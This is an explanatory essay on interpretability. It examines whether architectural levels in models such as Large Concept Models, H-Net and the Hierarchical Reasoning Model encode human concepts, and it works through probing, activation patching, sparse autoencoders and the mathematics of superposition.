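# Designed levels in neural networks and the human concepts they are assumed to hold

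## Designed levels, human concepts and the inference from one to the other

A neural network works on vectors, which are lists of numbers, and its designers choose what each input vector stands for. In a language model, it is usually a word or a piece of a word. Some architectures also have a stage for a different unit, such as a square patch of an image, a chunk of bytes, a sentence or a step in a plan. A stage with its own unit and its own vectors is a *designed level*. People have concepts that match these units (objects for parts of a picture, ideas for sentences, subgoals for steps in a plan). The architecture alone does not show that the vectors at a designed level encode those concepts, though the match makes this easy to assume. It may be true of a given network, but checking it takes experiments on the trained network.

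### What a transformer computes

Almost all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer splits the text into *tokens*, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table, typically with hundreds or thousands of entries per vector. These vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied OpenAI model, has twelve layers.

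Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "bank" can take in something from the vector at "river". A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what was already there. In the notation that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of language models, the state $x^l$ that enters layer $l$ becomes

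$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \text{Attn}(x^l) + \text{FFN}\big(x^l + \text{Attn}(x^l)\big).$$

Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The designers choose the input format and the training target, but the numbers in between result from training, and nobody assigns them a meaning.

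A plain transformer keeps one vector per token in every layer, and a designed level changes that arrangement in some part of the network. Image transformers cut a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small puzzle-solving network, has a slowly updating module that its designers describe as a planner. The most explicit case is the Large Concept Model, which Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues at Meta described in *Large Concept Models* (2024). Software splits the text into sentences, and an existing encoder called SONAR turns each sentence into one vector of fixed size. A transformer then predicts the next sentence's vector, and SONAR's decoder turns that prediction back into words. Barrault and colleagues call each sentence vector a "concept".

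### Three meanings of "level"

"Level" can mean the size of the unit that a module processes, the module's place in the design (which part feeds which), or a degree of abstraction that a person would recognise, as "animal" is more abstract than "poodle". Architecture diagrams tend to make these three look like one thing, with bigger units in higher boxes and more abstract content inside them.

A designed level need not hold human concepts. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes ConceptLM, a language model whose "concept" is the average of the vectors of four adjacent tokens. The boundary falls after every fourth token regardless of the words, so one unit may contain the end of one phrase and the start of the next. The unit is larger than a token, but there is no particular reason to expect a person to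 have a name for it. The concept module's position is also odd for a "higher" level. In the versions based on GPT-2, it comes before the first layer, so it averages token vectors that no layer has yet processed.

The GPT-2 versions of ConceptLM matched the largest ordinary baseline with 76% of the training tokens. This result supports predicting a summary of the next four tokens as a training target, but it has little bearing on whether the averages used as summaries correspond to anything in human thought.

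Abstraction can also increase while the unit stays the same size. *Beyond Tokens* (Iyer, Somani et al., 2026) proposes training models to predict concepts instead of exact strings, and notes that "father" may fall under the broader concept PARENT. Both are one word long, so a model could learn the broader category without processing anything larger than a word.

Shani (2026), who co-wrote that proposal, draws the general distinction in *From Found to Designed*, a position paper on building concepts into language models. Shani writes that working above the token level and working over human concepts "are separate properties that are easy to conflate". The paper's example is the hourglass transformer, which shortens token sequences into coarser units to reduce the computation attention needs, with no claim about concepts.

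### The inference and its missing premise

Written out, the tempting line of thought is short:

1. The architecture has a level for unit U.
2. The vectors at that level stand for U.
3. So those vectors encode the human concepts that belong to U.

The review *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) comes close to making this inference. It describes Large Concept Models as predicting sentence-level representations and credits them with "a human-like manner of understanding and processing language". Barrault and colleagues are more cautious about equating sentences with concepts. They assume that a concept corresponds to a sentence, as a proof of feasibility, and concede that a sentence of more than 120 characters could reasonably count as several concepts.

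The strength of the claim in step 3 depends on what counts as a human concept. Shani follows the usual definition in cognitive science: a mental representation that lets people categorise objects, events and ideas, supports generalisation and communication, and stays stable across encounters and individuals. For most experiments on networks, it is enough to treat a concept as a category that people use and can name, such as a word meaning, an object or a subgoal. Step 2 does not meet even this weaker standard. A sentence vector stands for its sentence in the sense that an encoder computed it from the sentence and a decoder can recover the words. A compressed file stands for a document in the same sense, but people don't expect its bytes to be organised by the document's ideas.

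The argument therefore needs the premise that training with this objective on this data leads the network to arrange the vectors for U by the concepts people apply to U. This premise has some support for SONAR, since Meta trained the encoder partly on translation, which rewards placing sentences with the same meaning close together. But that support comes from the translation data, not from the use of sentences as the unit.

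Two models can have sentence levels that look alike on a diagram but different training targets. *SONAR-LLM* (2025) describes a model with the same sentence unit and frozen encoder as the Large Concept Model. The simplest Large Concept Model is trained to minimise the squared distance between the predicted vector and the true one. SONAR-LLM instead decodes its predicted vector and is trained on errors in the resulting words. A prediction that is close to the right vector but decodes to the wrong name can receive a small penalty under the distance measure and a much larger one under the word-by-word measure.

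Neural module networks provide an older and cleaner demonstration. They answer a question by running a small program made of trainable modules. For "All the dogs are black", the program counts the output of `find[dogs]`, counts the output of `filter[black](find[dogs])` and compares the two numbers. Designers usually trained such networks only on the final answer, and readers assumed that each module did what its name described. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. They had experts mark which boxes in an image each module should select, and scored the modules from 0 to 1 on how well their selections agreed with the experts'. A network with 71.2% accuracy on the task scored 0.11, where the best achievable score was about 0.89.

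The modules had divided the work differently from what their names suggested. If the counting module had access to the visual features, it could do the finding itself. If the word vector for "dogs" already carried information from the neighbouring word "black", `find` could pick out only the black dogs and leave `filter` with nothing to do. Subramanian and colleagues then gave the counting module less information, used word vectors that were unaffected by neighbouring words, and pretrained `find` and `filter` on labelled objects. Agreement rose to 0.47, with accuracy at 68.7%. Deliberate changes to design and training can therefore make the missing premise truer. Ordinary training pressure may not, since on images the more faithful networks generalised no better than the others. The study examined modules for operations rather than vectors for units, so it is a precedent and not a direct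 test, but the gap between the label and the learned function is the same.

### Four tests, on one sentence

What would count as checking the premise? Philosophers have worked on a version of this question. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish an internal state that carries information from one that holds it in a usable format, and both from one that the system actually uses. Harding (2023), whose criteria *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out, likewise asks for information about a property and for the system's use of that information in the task. Designed levels call for two further questions, about whether concepts are separable and about where they sit. That makes four tests:

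1. Is the content there?
2. Does one direction carry one concept?
3. Does the network use it?
4. Is it held at this level and not at another?

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions about short invented texts with "true", "false" or "unknown". One sentence from the experiment is "Dave is nice." A Large Concept Model would represent this sentence with a single SONAR vector. These three models have no sentence level, but the full stop comes last, so its vector can carry information from every word before it and is the nearest thing they have to a sentence vector.

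To test whether a network's vectors contain a concept, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from the vectors. For niceness, they would collect the vectors at the full stops of many sentences, some calling a person nice and some not, and check whether the probe can tell them apart on sentences it was not trained on. Most probes are linear, which means they take a weighted sum of the vector's entries. This restriction matters because a more powerful probe could do processing that the network has not done. Baker and colleagues point out, for example, that the signal leaving the retina already contains the identity of the object in view, but only in a form that needs much more processing. *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025), a study of what language models encode about text they have yet to write, raises the same worry that a complex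 probe may use correlations to infer a plan that is not present in the model.

A *direction* is a line in the vector space along which a network may write a feature and later layers may read it. Even if the probe for "nice" succeeds, the direction it finds may respond just as strongly to "kind", "clever" or any other praise. This is plausible because earlier work that Chauhan and colleagues cite found that language models collect sentiment at punctuation marks. Directions that respond to several unrelated features are called *polysemantic*. They are common because networks can store more features than a vector has dimensions (*superposition*).

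To pull such mixtures apart, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as $x$ has dimensions. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $a$ lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active. The second term pushes most of those strengths to zero. With luck, one entry then responds to niceness and little else. The dictionaries are not fully stable: Shani cites comparisons in which only a fraction of the entries came back when researchers retrained with a different random seed.

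A probe cannot show whether the network uses the information it finds, because a vector can contain information that no later step uses. Testing for use requires changing the network's internal state. *Ablation* removes part of that state, usually by setting it to zero, and measures what the output loses. *Activation patching* copies an internal state from one run into another and measures which features of the first run appear in the second run's output.

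Chauhan and colleagues tested whether punctuation was necessary and whether it was sufficient. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, zeroing the full stops and the question mark ruined the answers, while zeroing everything else preserved them. Both results held in one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and in none of Gemma's. The full stops were necessary in layers 0 to 4 of GPT-2, and the question mark alone was enough in its later layers.

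Patching replaced the vector at the full stop of "Dave is nice." with the one from "Ben is purple.", and the model was then asked whether Ben is purple. If it agrees, the full stop's vector carried that fact. In DeepSeek the swap succeeded about 20% of the time in most layers and about 60% at layer 4. Guessing among the three answers would succeed roughly a third of the time. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, and in Gemma the swap had almost no effect. The swaps are probably better evidence than the zeroing experiments, because restoring more of the zeroed tokens at one layer of GPT-2 made the answers *worse*. This suggests that a network with most of its state deleted is a poor guide to the intact one.

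Researchers can test whether content is held at one level and not another by comparing positions and layers within a network. When Chauhan and colleagues swapped the words of the first sentence but not its full stop, the new content took hold in the early layers but not in later ones. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, this effect declined as the effect of swapping the full stop peaked, which fits a transfer of content from several word tokens to a single token a few layers later. Gemma showed the decline without the peak, so the full stop never took over the content in that model.

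A test of what a designed level contributes has to include networks that lack one. Pochinkov and colleagues took Llama 3.2 3B, an ordinary token-by-token model, and recorded its state at the line break before each new paragraph. They trained a linear map from that state to the SONAR vector of the paragraph the model was about to write, then decoded the result into text. A second language model rated 76% of the decoded texts as at least in a related subject area, against 4% for text generated with no context. Only 3% also matched the real paragraph in moderately specific detail. Some of the 76% may be due to the map predicting the next topic from the previous one. Still, the gist of a whole paragraph could be decoded from a single token position in a model with no sentence or paragraph level, so finding a sentence's gist in a sentence vector is weak evidence that the sentence level is responsible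 for it.

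## What designers claim for their levels, and why the claim is plausible

Llama 3.2 3B can hold the gist of a paragraph without a sentence level, so designers need another reason to build one. Barrault and colleagues acknowledge the objection that ordinary language models may learn a hierarchy implicitly. They reply that a model with an explicit hierarchy is better suited to writing long, coherent text, but they state this as an assumption, not a result.

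### Planning above the word

Barrault and colleagues define a concept as "an abstract atomic idea", and they want their model to reason over such ideas instead of words. Their reasons come from how people speak and read. Someone preparing a fifteen-minute talk usually outlines a sequence of ideas rather than scripting every word. The next time, the speaker may use different words or even a different language, but the outline stays the same. Similarly, readers remember which part of a long document to search for a fact.

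The designers expect this design to make long output easier to read and to let users edit it locally. Both claims are about the output text, which could be easy to read and edit even if no direction in the underlying vectors matched anything a person could name. Their claim about language independence is about the vectors. They say the model captures the reasoning itself and not its expression in a particular language. This is a strong claim, but *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, a review, goes further and credits these models with "human-like" understanding.

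Barrault and colleagues tested whether adding a plan level above the sentences improves coherence. They split documents into paragraphs, had Llama-3.1-8B write topic descriptions for them, and trained a Large Concept Model to predict a plan vector at each paragraph break. A language model judge rated the coherence of this model's output at 2.82 out of 5, against 2.74 for a model of the same size without plans. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the spread of the scores, 0.6 to 0.7 points. Both models had a sentence level, so the experiment cannot show that sentences are better units than tokens. The topical content of the plans also came from Llama's descriptions, so the method is closer to training on labels than to learning concepts without them.

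The results on fluency were mixed. Barrault and colleagues had a larger version of the Large Concept Model expand news summaries into longer texts, and an automatic classifier rated how grammatically acceptable the sentences were. On one dataset the model scored 0.47, while three ordinary models of similar size scored between 0.84 and 0.96. On the other it scored 0.60, higher than one of the three.

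Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, make a fuller psychological case for one vector per sentence. People soon forget a sentence's exact wording but remember the event or situation it described. Their Thought Gestalt model imitates this by generating each sentence token by token, with access to earlier sentences only through one vector for each of the last 40. Unlike the Large Concept Model, it has no frozen encoder and learns its sentence vectors entirely from errors in predicting words, including the words of later sentences.

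The model reached 2–4% lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than GPT-2 models trained on the same data, and the advantage shrank when Borazjanizadeh and McClelland replaced sentences with arbitrary spans of tokens. This is decent evidence that sentence boundaries are good places to cut a text, but not evidence about how the vectors are organised. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland treat sentence boundaries only as a proxy for the boundaries between thoughts.

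### Learned chunks and slow planners

H-Net is a language model that reads raw bytes (one for each English letter) and learns where to group them into chunks. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, list interpretability among its benefits. They support this with pictures of where the trained model draws chunk boundaries. A version with two stages of chunking often groups words that belong together, for example "the backbone" and "such as".

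Sensible boundaries emerge without supervision, but a boundary only determines which bytes are grouped together. The group's vector could still encode almost anything about those bytes. The words "such as", for example, form a natural group but are not much of a concept.

Hwang and colleagues offer their larger claims as intuition or hypothesis. They suggest that further stages of chunking "represent higher order meanings", and that H-Net might reason better because it works over its own learned concepts. Hwang's coauthors Gu and Wang are less cautious in a company post, *Hierarchical modeling*, where they write that the model learns to compress raw data "into meaningful concepts". Gu's research group, Goomba Lab, is more careful in its post *H-Nets*. It gives compression into semantic units as the goal and describes the extent of the models' success as "currently not known", though it counts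 the way H-Net improves with more training data as evidence of some success.

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model with a high-level module responsible for "slow, abstract planning" and a low-level module for fast, detailed computation. They took the idea from the brain, where higher cortical areas integrate information over longer periods. They add in a footnote that "high-level" and "low-level" are conceptual abstractions that do not correspond to particular brain rhythms.

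The two modules have the same internal architecture and dimensions but differ in how often they update and what they connect to. Any division into planning and execution must therefore come from those differences and from training. Wang and colleagues leave open which algorithms the trained network implements.

Four arguments could lead a reader to conclude that the levels in these designs hold human concepts. The designers rely on parts of these arguments, but none of the papers sets out all four.

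### Compression through a bottleneck

SONAR's decoder gets no information about the input sentence except its fixed-size vector. In many translation models, the decoder can also attend to every word of the input, but Meta removed that connection when it designed SONAR. Since a small vector cannot hold everything, it seems natural that it would lose the wording and keep the meaning.

Whether it does depends on the training target. Let $x$ be the input sentence, $f$ the encoder, $g$ the decoder and $y$ the text the network should produce. Training looks for

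$$\min_{f,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(g(f(x)),\,y\big)\big],$$

where $L$ measures the error in the output. Nothing in this formula refers to meaning. When space is short, the encoder keeps whatever details of $x$ reduce the error in $y$ the most. If $y$ is the same sentence again, then spelling, digits and word order are all worth keeping. If $y$ is a translation, much of the wording matters less, but names and numbers matter as much as before. If $y$ is the text that follows, as in the Thought Gestalt model, a vector may hold the topic along with the author's style and the formatting of the document.

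The argument therefore needs a vector too small to hold the wording, and a target that concepts summarise more efficiently than anything else. SONAR's training mixed translation with reconstruction, so it rewarded preserving both meaning and wording. Barrault and colleagues discuss this tension among the limitations of their work. A model that loses names and numbers will fail at many language tasks, but keeping every detail leaves little room for abstraction. Most sentences in a large corpus are also unique, so a faithful vector for each one gives the model few repeated units from which to generalise. They also report that SONAR reconstructs links and code surprisingly well, which suggests that its vectors are large enough to retain surface form.

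H-Net's bottleneck has a way around it. Its decoder adds the output of the main network, which works on chunks, to a direct copy of the finer-grained encoder state:

$$z = \text{Dechunk}(\hat z, p) + \text{Linear}(\hat x).$$

Here $\hat z$ is the main network's output, $p$ contains the boundary scores and $\hat x$ is the encoder state. Because the second term can carry details, the main network may be able to specialise in more abstract content. However, training only penalises errors in the final output, so it does not require this specialisation.

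The boundaries may follow predictability more than meaning. In the two-stage H-Net, the first stage often marks boundaries at the first few characters of a word, and Hwang and colleagues explain that the rest are then easy to predict.

### Updating more slowly

In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the low-level module takes $T$ steps for every step of the high-level module. The high-level state $z_H$ changes only at the end of each cycle:

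$$z_H^i = \begin{cases} f_H(z_H^{i-1}, z_L^i) & \text{if } i \text{ is a multiple of } T,\\ z_H^{i-1} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $z_L$ is the low-level state. A state that stays fixed for $T$ steps cannot track what happens at each of them. The natural guess is that it contains something useful throughout the cycle, such as a subgoal.

A slow schedule, though, limits how often a state changes, not what it contains. Photographs of a chessboard taken every ten moves change slowly, but each one still shows every piece. To infer abstraction from slowness, one would also have to show that the slow module does not need detail or cannot store it. Neither seems true here, because the two modules are the same size and the network produces its final answer from the high-level state alone. For a Sudoku puzzle, that state must eventually specify the digit in every cell.

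Wang and colleagues found that training makes the modules different. They measured the effective number of dimensions along which each module's states vary while the model solves Sudoku puzzles. It was about 90 for the high-level module and 30 for the low-level one, but close to 41 for both in an untrained copy. They compare this with the mouse cortex, where higher areas also have higher-dimensional activity, and they stress that the evidence is correlational. The evidence is also ambiguous about abstraction, because a state that recorded every cell of the grid would vary along many dimensions too.

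### Decoding into text

Because SONAR has a decoder, people can read the vectors of a Large Concept Model as sentences, which is not true of most internal states. But if a vector decodes to "Dave is nice.", the sentence does not reveal how the vector stores niceness, or whether it stores niceness separately from Dave. Suppose a decoder $D$ turns the vector $z$ into text. Now rearrange the vector space with any reversible function $R$, and build a new decoder that undoes the rearrangement first:

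$$D'(u) = D\big(R^{-1}(u)\big), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad D'\big(R(z)\big) = D(z).$$

The text is identical for every $z$, even though $R$ could bend a space in which one direction tracks niceness until no direction does. Training probably doesn't produce such a distortion, but we can't rule it out from readable output alone.

The same gap affects the claim about editing. A user can change a sentence, encode the new version and replace the old vector with the new one without knowing how the vectors are organised. Changing only the niceness in an existing vector would require that there be a direction for niceness and that moving along it not change how the vector represents Dave. Experiments would have to establish both.

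Decoding is also less reliable for vectors a model predicts than for vectors computed from real sentences. Barrault and colleagues warn that small prediction errors can produce vectors that do not decode to a valid sentence.

A decoder can also impose its own format on what it reads. Wang and colleagues passed intermediate states of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model through its output network to get draft solutions. In mazes, the drafts appeared to show the model trying several paths before settling on one. But the output network can only produce grids, so it will turn any state into a draft grid. This method would probably miss a subgoal stored in some other form.

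### Invariance across languages and media

If "Dave is nice." and "Dave est gentil." get the same vector, the vector can't depend on English spelling or French word endings. If spoken versions also get that vector, it can't depend on whether the sentence is spoken or written. This is perhaps the strongest of the four arguments, because it identifies what the vector must leave out, namely whatever differs between the versions.

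Barrault and colleagues have some evidence that the invariance is useful. They trained their Large Concept Model only on English, then had it summarise news articles in 42 languages. On the six languages that both it and Llama-3.1-8B officially support, its average score for overlap with reference summaries was 20.2, against 19.7 for Llama. Nearly all of that lead comes from English, but roughly matching Llama on the other five languages is still a good result for a model that saw only English in its own training. Its ability to handle those languages comes largely from SONAR, which Meta had already trained on 200 languages.

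Removing what differs between translations leaves everything they share, including a sentence's names, numbers, relations and overall topic, which could all be mixed together in one point. Training on translation pairs brings together sentences that mean the same thing. A direction for niceness requires "Dave is nice." to differ from "Dave is tall." in much the same way as "Ben is nice." differs from "Ben is tall." These sentences have different meanings, and translation pairs do not directly train this kind of regularity among them. Barrault and colleagues concede that SONAR offers no special guarantee about where it places loosely related sentences.

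### What an auditor would gain

If the inference held, a model would be much easier to check. Barrault and colleagues trained their largest model on 2.7 trillion tokens in 142.4 billion sentences, or about 19 tokens per sentence. At that rate, a 1,000-token document becomes roughly 53 sentence vectors. GPT-2 small would produce 12,000 vectors for the same document, one per token in each of its twelve layers.

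The auditor would also know which part of the network to inspect. In a Large Concept Model, information from earlier sentences can reach the next one only through the sentence vectors. If those vectors had a known direction for each concept, the auditor could monitor a handful of directions at one point in the network and intervene there when necessary. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the equivalent would be to read one high-level state per cycle to learn the current subgoal.

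The Large Concept Model has this fixed place only at its input and output. In between, a transformer converts the sentence vectors into its own internal format and processes them through ordinary layers (19 in the largest model). SONAR's decoder was not built to read the states in those layers. An auditor who inspected only the sentence vectors could therefore see which sentences went in and came out, but not the steps between them.

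## Theory of how many concepts one vector can hold

A sentence vector would be easiest to audit if each concept had its own entry. SONAR's vectors have 1,024 entries, so this scheme would allow at most 1,024 concepts. A network can represent many more through superposition, in which concepts share entries, but then an entry no longer stands for a single concept.

The idea arose in studies of word vectors, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) recounts. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give the example of "tie", whose vector is a sum of several directions. The most important of these lie close to words for clothing and for competition records. The first clear demonstration in trained networks came from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who used networks small enough to inspect completely.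 They assume that each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$, and that the network's vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength $x_i$ of its feature:

$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_n w_n.$$

An absent feature has strength zero. With $d$ dimensions, superposition means that the network represents $n > d$ features this way.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a two-dimensional vector has to record whether a sentence calls someone nice, tall or purple. Two of these features could have a coordinate each, but that leaves no room for the third. Superposition instead spaces three directions of length 1 evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

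$$w_{\text{nice}} = (1, 0), \quad w_{\text{tall}} = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_{\text{purple}} = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

A feature's reading is the dot product of its direction with $h$ (matching entries are multiplied and the results added). The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so "Dave is nice." gives a reading of 1 for niceness and −0.5 for each of the other two features. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, removes the unwanted readings.

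| Active features | $h$ | Readings (nice, tall, purple) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| nice | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| nice and tall | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If Dave is both nice and tall, the right features are still recovered, but at half strength. If the features have unequal strengths $a$ and $b$, their recovered values are $a - b/2$ and $b - a/2$, so the weaker one disappears if it is no more than half as strong as the other. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel out and the vector is the same as for a sentence with none of the features, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

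Ivanitskiy and colleagues show the same collision using red, green and blue instead of the three adjectives. A dark red and a medium salmon get identical vectors, because the salmon is the dark red plus equal amounts of all three colours. If at most two of the three colours can be present, each vector can come from only one combination of amounts.

This arrangement is cheap when features rarely occur together. Let each of the three be active independently on a fraction $p$ of inputs. A network that gives two features their own coordinates and drops the third is wrong whenever the third is active, which happens with probability $p$. The 120-degree arrangement is wrong only when at least two are active:

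$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

For $p = 0.01$, the error rate is 1% with separate coordinates and about 0.03% with sharing. Sharing gives fewer errors for any $p$ below one half, if every wrong input counts equally.

The drawback is that neither coordinate of $h$ has a clear meaning. The first is 1 for nice and −0.5 for tall or purple. The second is positive for tall, negative for purple, and zero for nice or when no feature is present. Both coordinates are polysemantic, although each feature still has a single direction.

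How well features can be recovered also depends on the decoder. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through an even smaller case in which two features share a single number, $h = x_1 - x_2$. If both features are rare, a ReLU decoder recovers them almost perfectly, but the best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each, however rare they are. A low score from a linear probe therefore does not show that a feature is absent.

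### What training chooses

That an arrangement is possible does not mean a network will learn it. To see what networks do learn, Elhage and colleagues generated artificial features, each of which was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network compressed these into fewer dimensions and tried to restore them using

$$x_i' = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i).$$

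Training minimised the squared error, giving more weight to features the experimenters marked as important. A negative bias $b_i$ pushes small positive interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it.

With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how often the features were active. When they were always active, it used one dimension for each of the two most important features and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. In related experiments, networks without the ReLU stored only as many features as they had dimensions, however rarely the features were active.

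The training target also matters, as a recent dispute about *computing* with shared neurons shows. Shi and colleagues describe a network that Braun and colleagues trained to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features using only 50 neurons. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and dropped the rest, so Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues later found that the setup had accidentally mixed the features in the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. On a clean version of the task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that training on squared error again made the network drop half the features. Training on the fourth power of the error made it share neurons among features, with each neuron serving 10 to 12. Both networks had the same number of neurons, so the size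 of a layer doesn't determine how a network arranges its features.

### A thousand dimensions

A space with many dimensions has far more room for directions that barely overlap. In a 1,024-dimensional space, the squared cosines between a unit vector and any 1,024 mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, by Pythagoras's theorem, so they average 1/1,024. The typical size of the cosine between two random directions is therefore about $\sqrt{1/1024} = 1/32$, or 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the two-dimensional example.

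Large overlaps are very rare. The probability that two random directions have a cosine above 0.25 or below −0.25 is less than

$$2e^{-1024 \times 0.25^2/2} = 2e^{-32},$$

or about 1 in 40 trillion. A million random directions form about 500 billion pairs, so there is roughly a 99% chance that none of them overlap that much. In general, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues cite as a reason to find superposition plausible.

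However, the interference adds up when many features are active at once. If $k$ features are active at strength 1, the reading on an inactive feature is random with a typical size of about $\sqrt{k}/32$. Suppose a decoder counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. With a million possible features, the expected number of false alarms per vector is:

| Active features $k$ | Typical interference | Expected false alarms |
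|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.14 | about 170 |
| 40 | 0.20 | about 5,700 |
| 100 | 0.31 | about 55,000 |

These figures are for random directions and a very simple decoder, and a trained network could improve on both. More generally, a vector can represent a very large number of features as long as only a few are active at a time. For ReLU-type decoders, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that recovery succeeds for almost all sets of up to roughly $d/\log n$ active features. Recovery is guaranteed for every possible set only up to roughly $\sqrt d$ active features, even with especially well-spaced directions. For $d = 1{,}024$ and a million features, these expressions come to 74 and 32, but the theorems establish the limits only up to constant factors.

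A vector of a given width can hold more features if a better decoder reads it. Shi and colleagues report that reading every combination of $k$ features with one linear map requires a width that grows almost as $k^2$. With a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each vector, the required width grows only in proportion to $k$, apart from a logarithmic factor. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons even when both storage and reading are linear.

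Computing with the features is harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit on networks of fixed depth and precision that must be able to perform any task from a given family, such as finding which listed pairs of features are both active. The number of outputs such a network can handle grows no faster than $d^2/\log d$. A network built for a single task can exceed this limit. This matters for Large Concept Models because their designers want them to reason over sentence vectors, which requires computation as well as storage.

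### Why a coordinate has no fixed meaning

Even without superposition, there may be no reason for a coordinate to match a concept. Just as a decoder can undo a rearrangement of the vectors it reads, so can the next module in a network. Suppose one module passes a vector $h$ to a second module, which begins by multiplying it by a matrix $W$. Choose any invertible matrix $R$. Alter the first module so that it outputs $Rh$, and replace $W$ in the second with $WR^{-1}$. The second module now computes

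$$(WR^{-1})(Rh) = Wh,$$

which is what it computed before. If the first module ends in a matrix of its own, multiplying that matrix by $R$ makes the necessary change there. The two networks produce the same output for every input, so a training loss that depends only on the output cannot favour one over the other. Elhage and colleagues make this argument for word vectors and give the residual stream of a transformer as another place where the coordinates are arbitrary.

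Suppose the first coordinate of $h$ holds niceness, $a$, and the second holds tallness, $b$. If $R$ rotates the vector by 45 degrees, the coordinates become

$$\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}.$$

After the rotation, both coordinates respond to niceness and tallness, but the two directions are still perpendicular and the vector has lost no information. Shi and colleagues use this example to show that polysemantic coordinates do not imply superposition. They also cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which features shared a neuron because of the random starting weights, even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

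A designed level is often this kind of interface between modules, and its coordinates are just as arbitrary when its vector is called a "concept" or a "plan". Freezing the SONAR encoder in a Large Concept Model prevents later training from rotating the sentence vectors, but it doesn't give their coordinates meanings. The simplest version of the model minimises squared distance, which doesn't give them meanings either, because rotation leaves distances unchanged.

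Some design choices do remove this freedom. A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating before it and rotating back afterwards usually changes the result. For example, ReLU alone turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. With the same 45-degree rotation first, $(1, -1)$ becomes $(\sqrt2, 0)$, ReLU leaves that unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a *privileged basis*, which can encourage features to line up with coordinates but doesn't guarantee it.

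A penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates also breaks the symmetry. The penalty is 1 for the vector $(1, 0)$ but about 1.41 after a 45-degree rotation, so it favours using few coordinates. Labels break the symmetry most directly. If training requires the third coordinate to predict whether a sentence calls someone nice, rotating niceness away from that coordinate increases the loss.

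But when there are more features than dimensions, no choice of $R$ can give every feature its own coordinate. Changing coordinates can separate niceness from tallness in the rotated example, but it can't separate all three features in the 120-degree arrangement.

### Fewer vectors for the same text

Sentences in the largest Large Concept Model's training data average about 19 tokens. A plain transformer with 1,024-dimensional vectors would represent a sentence of that length with 19,456 numbers in each layer, while SONAR uses 1,024 numbers for the whole sentence. Those 1,024 numbers can still be enough to store the exact wording. Choosing 19 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 300 bits. If each entry in the SONAR vector can take 256 distinguishable values, the vector can hold 8,192 bits, about 27 times as many.

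The difficulty is how many features have to be active at once. "Dave is nice." needs only a few, but a 19-token sentence may mention several people and things, what they did, and when. One vector for the whole sentence also has to record how these relate to each other. "Dave thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked Dave" contain the same words, so the vector needs some way to mark who thanked whom. It might have separate features for Dave as the person thanking and Dave as the person thanked, which would increase both the vocabulary of features and the number active at once.

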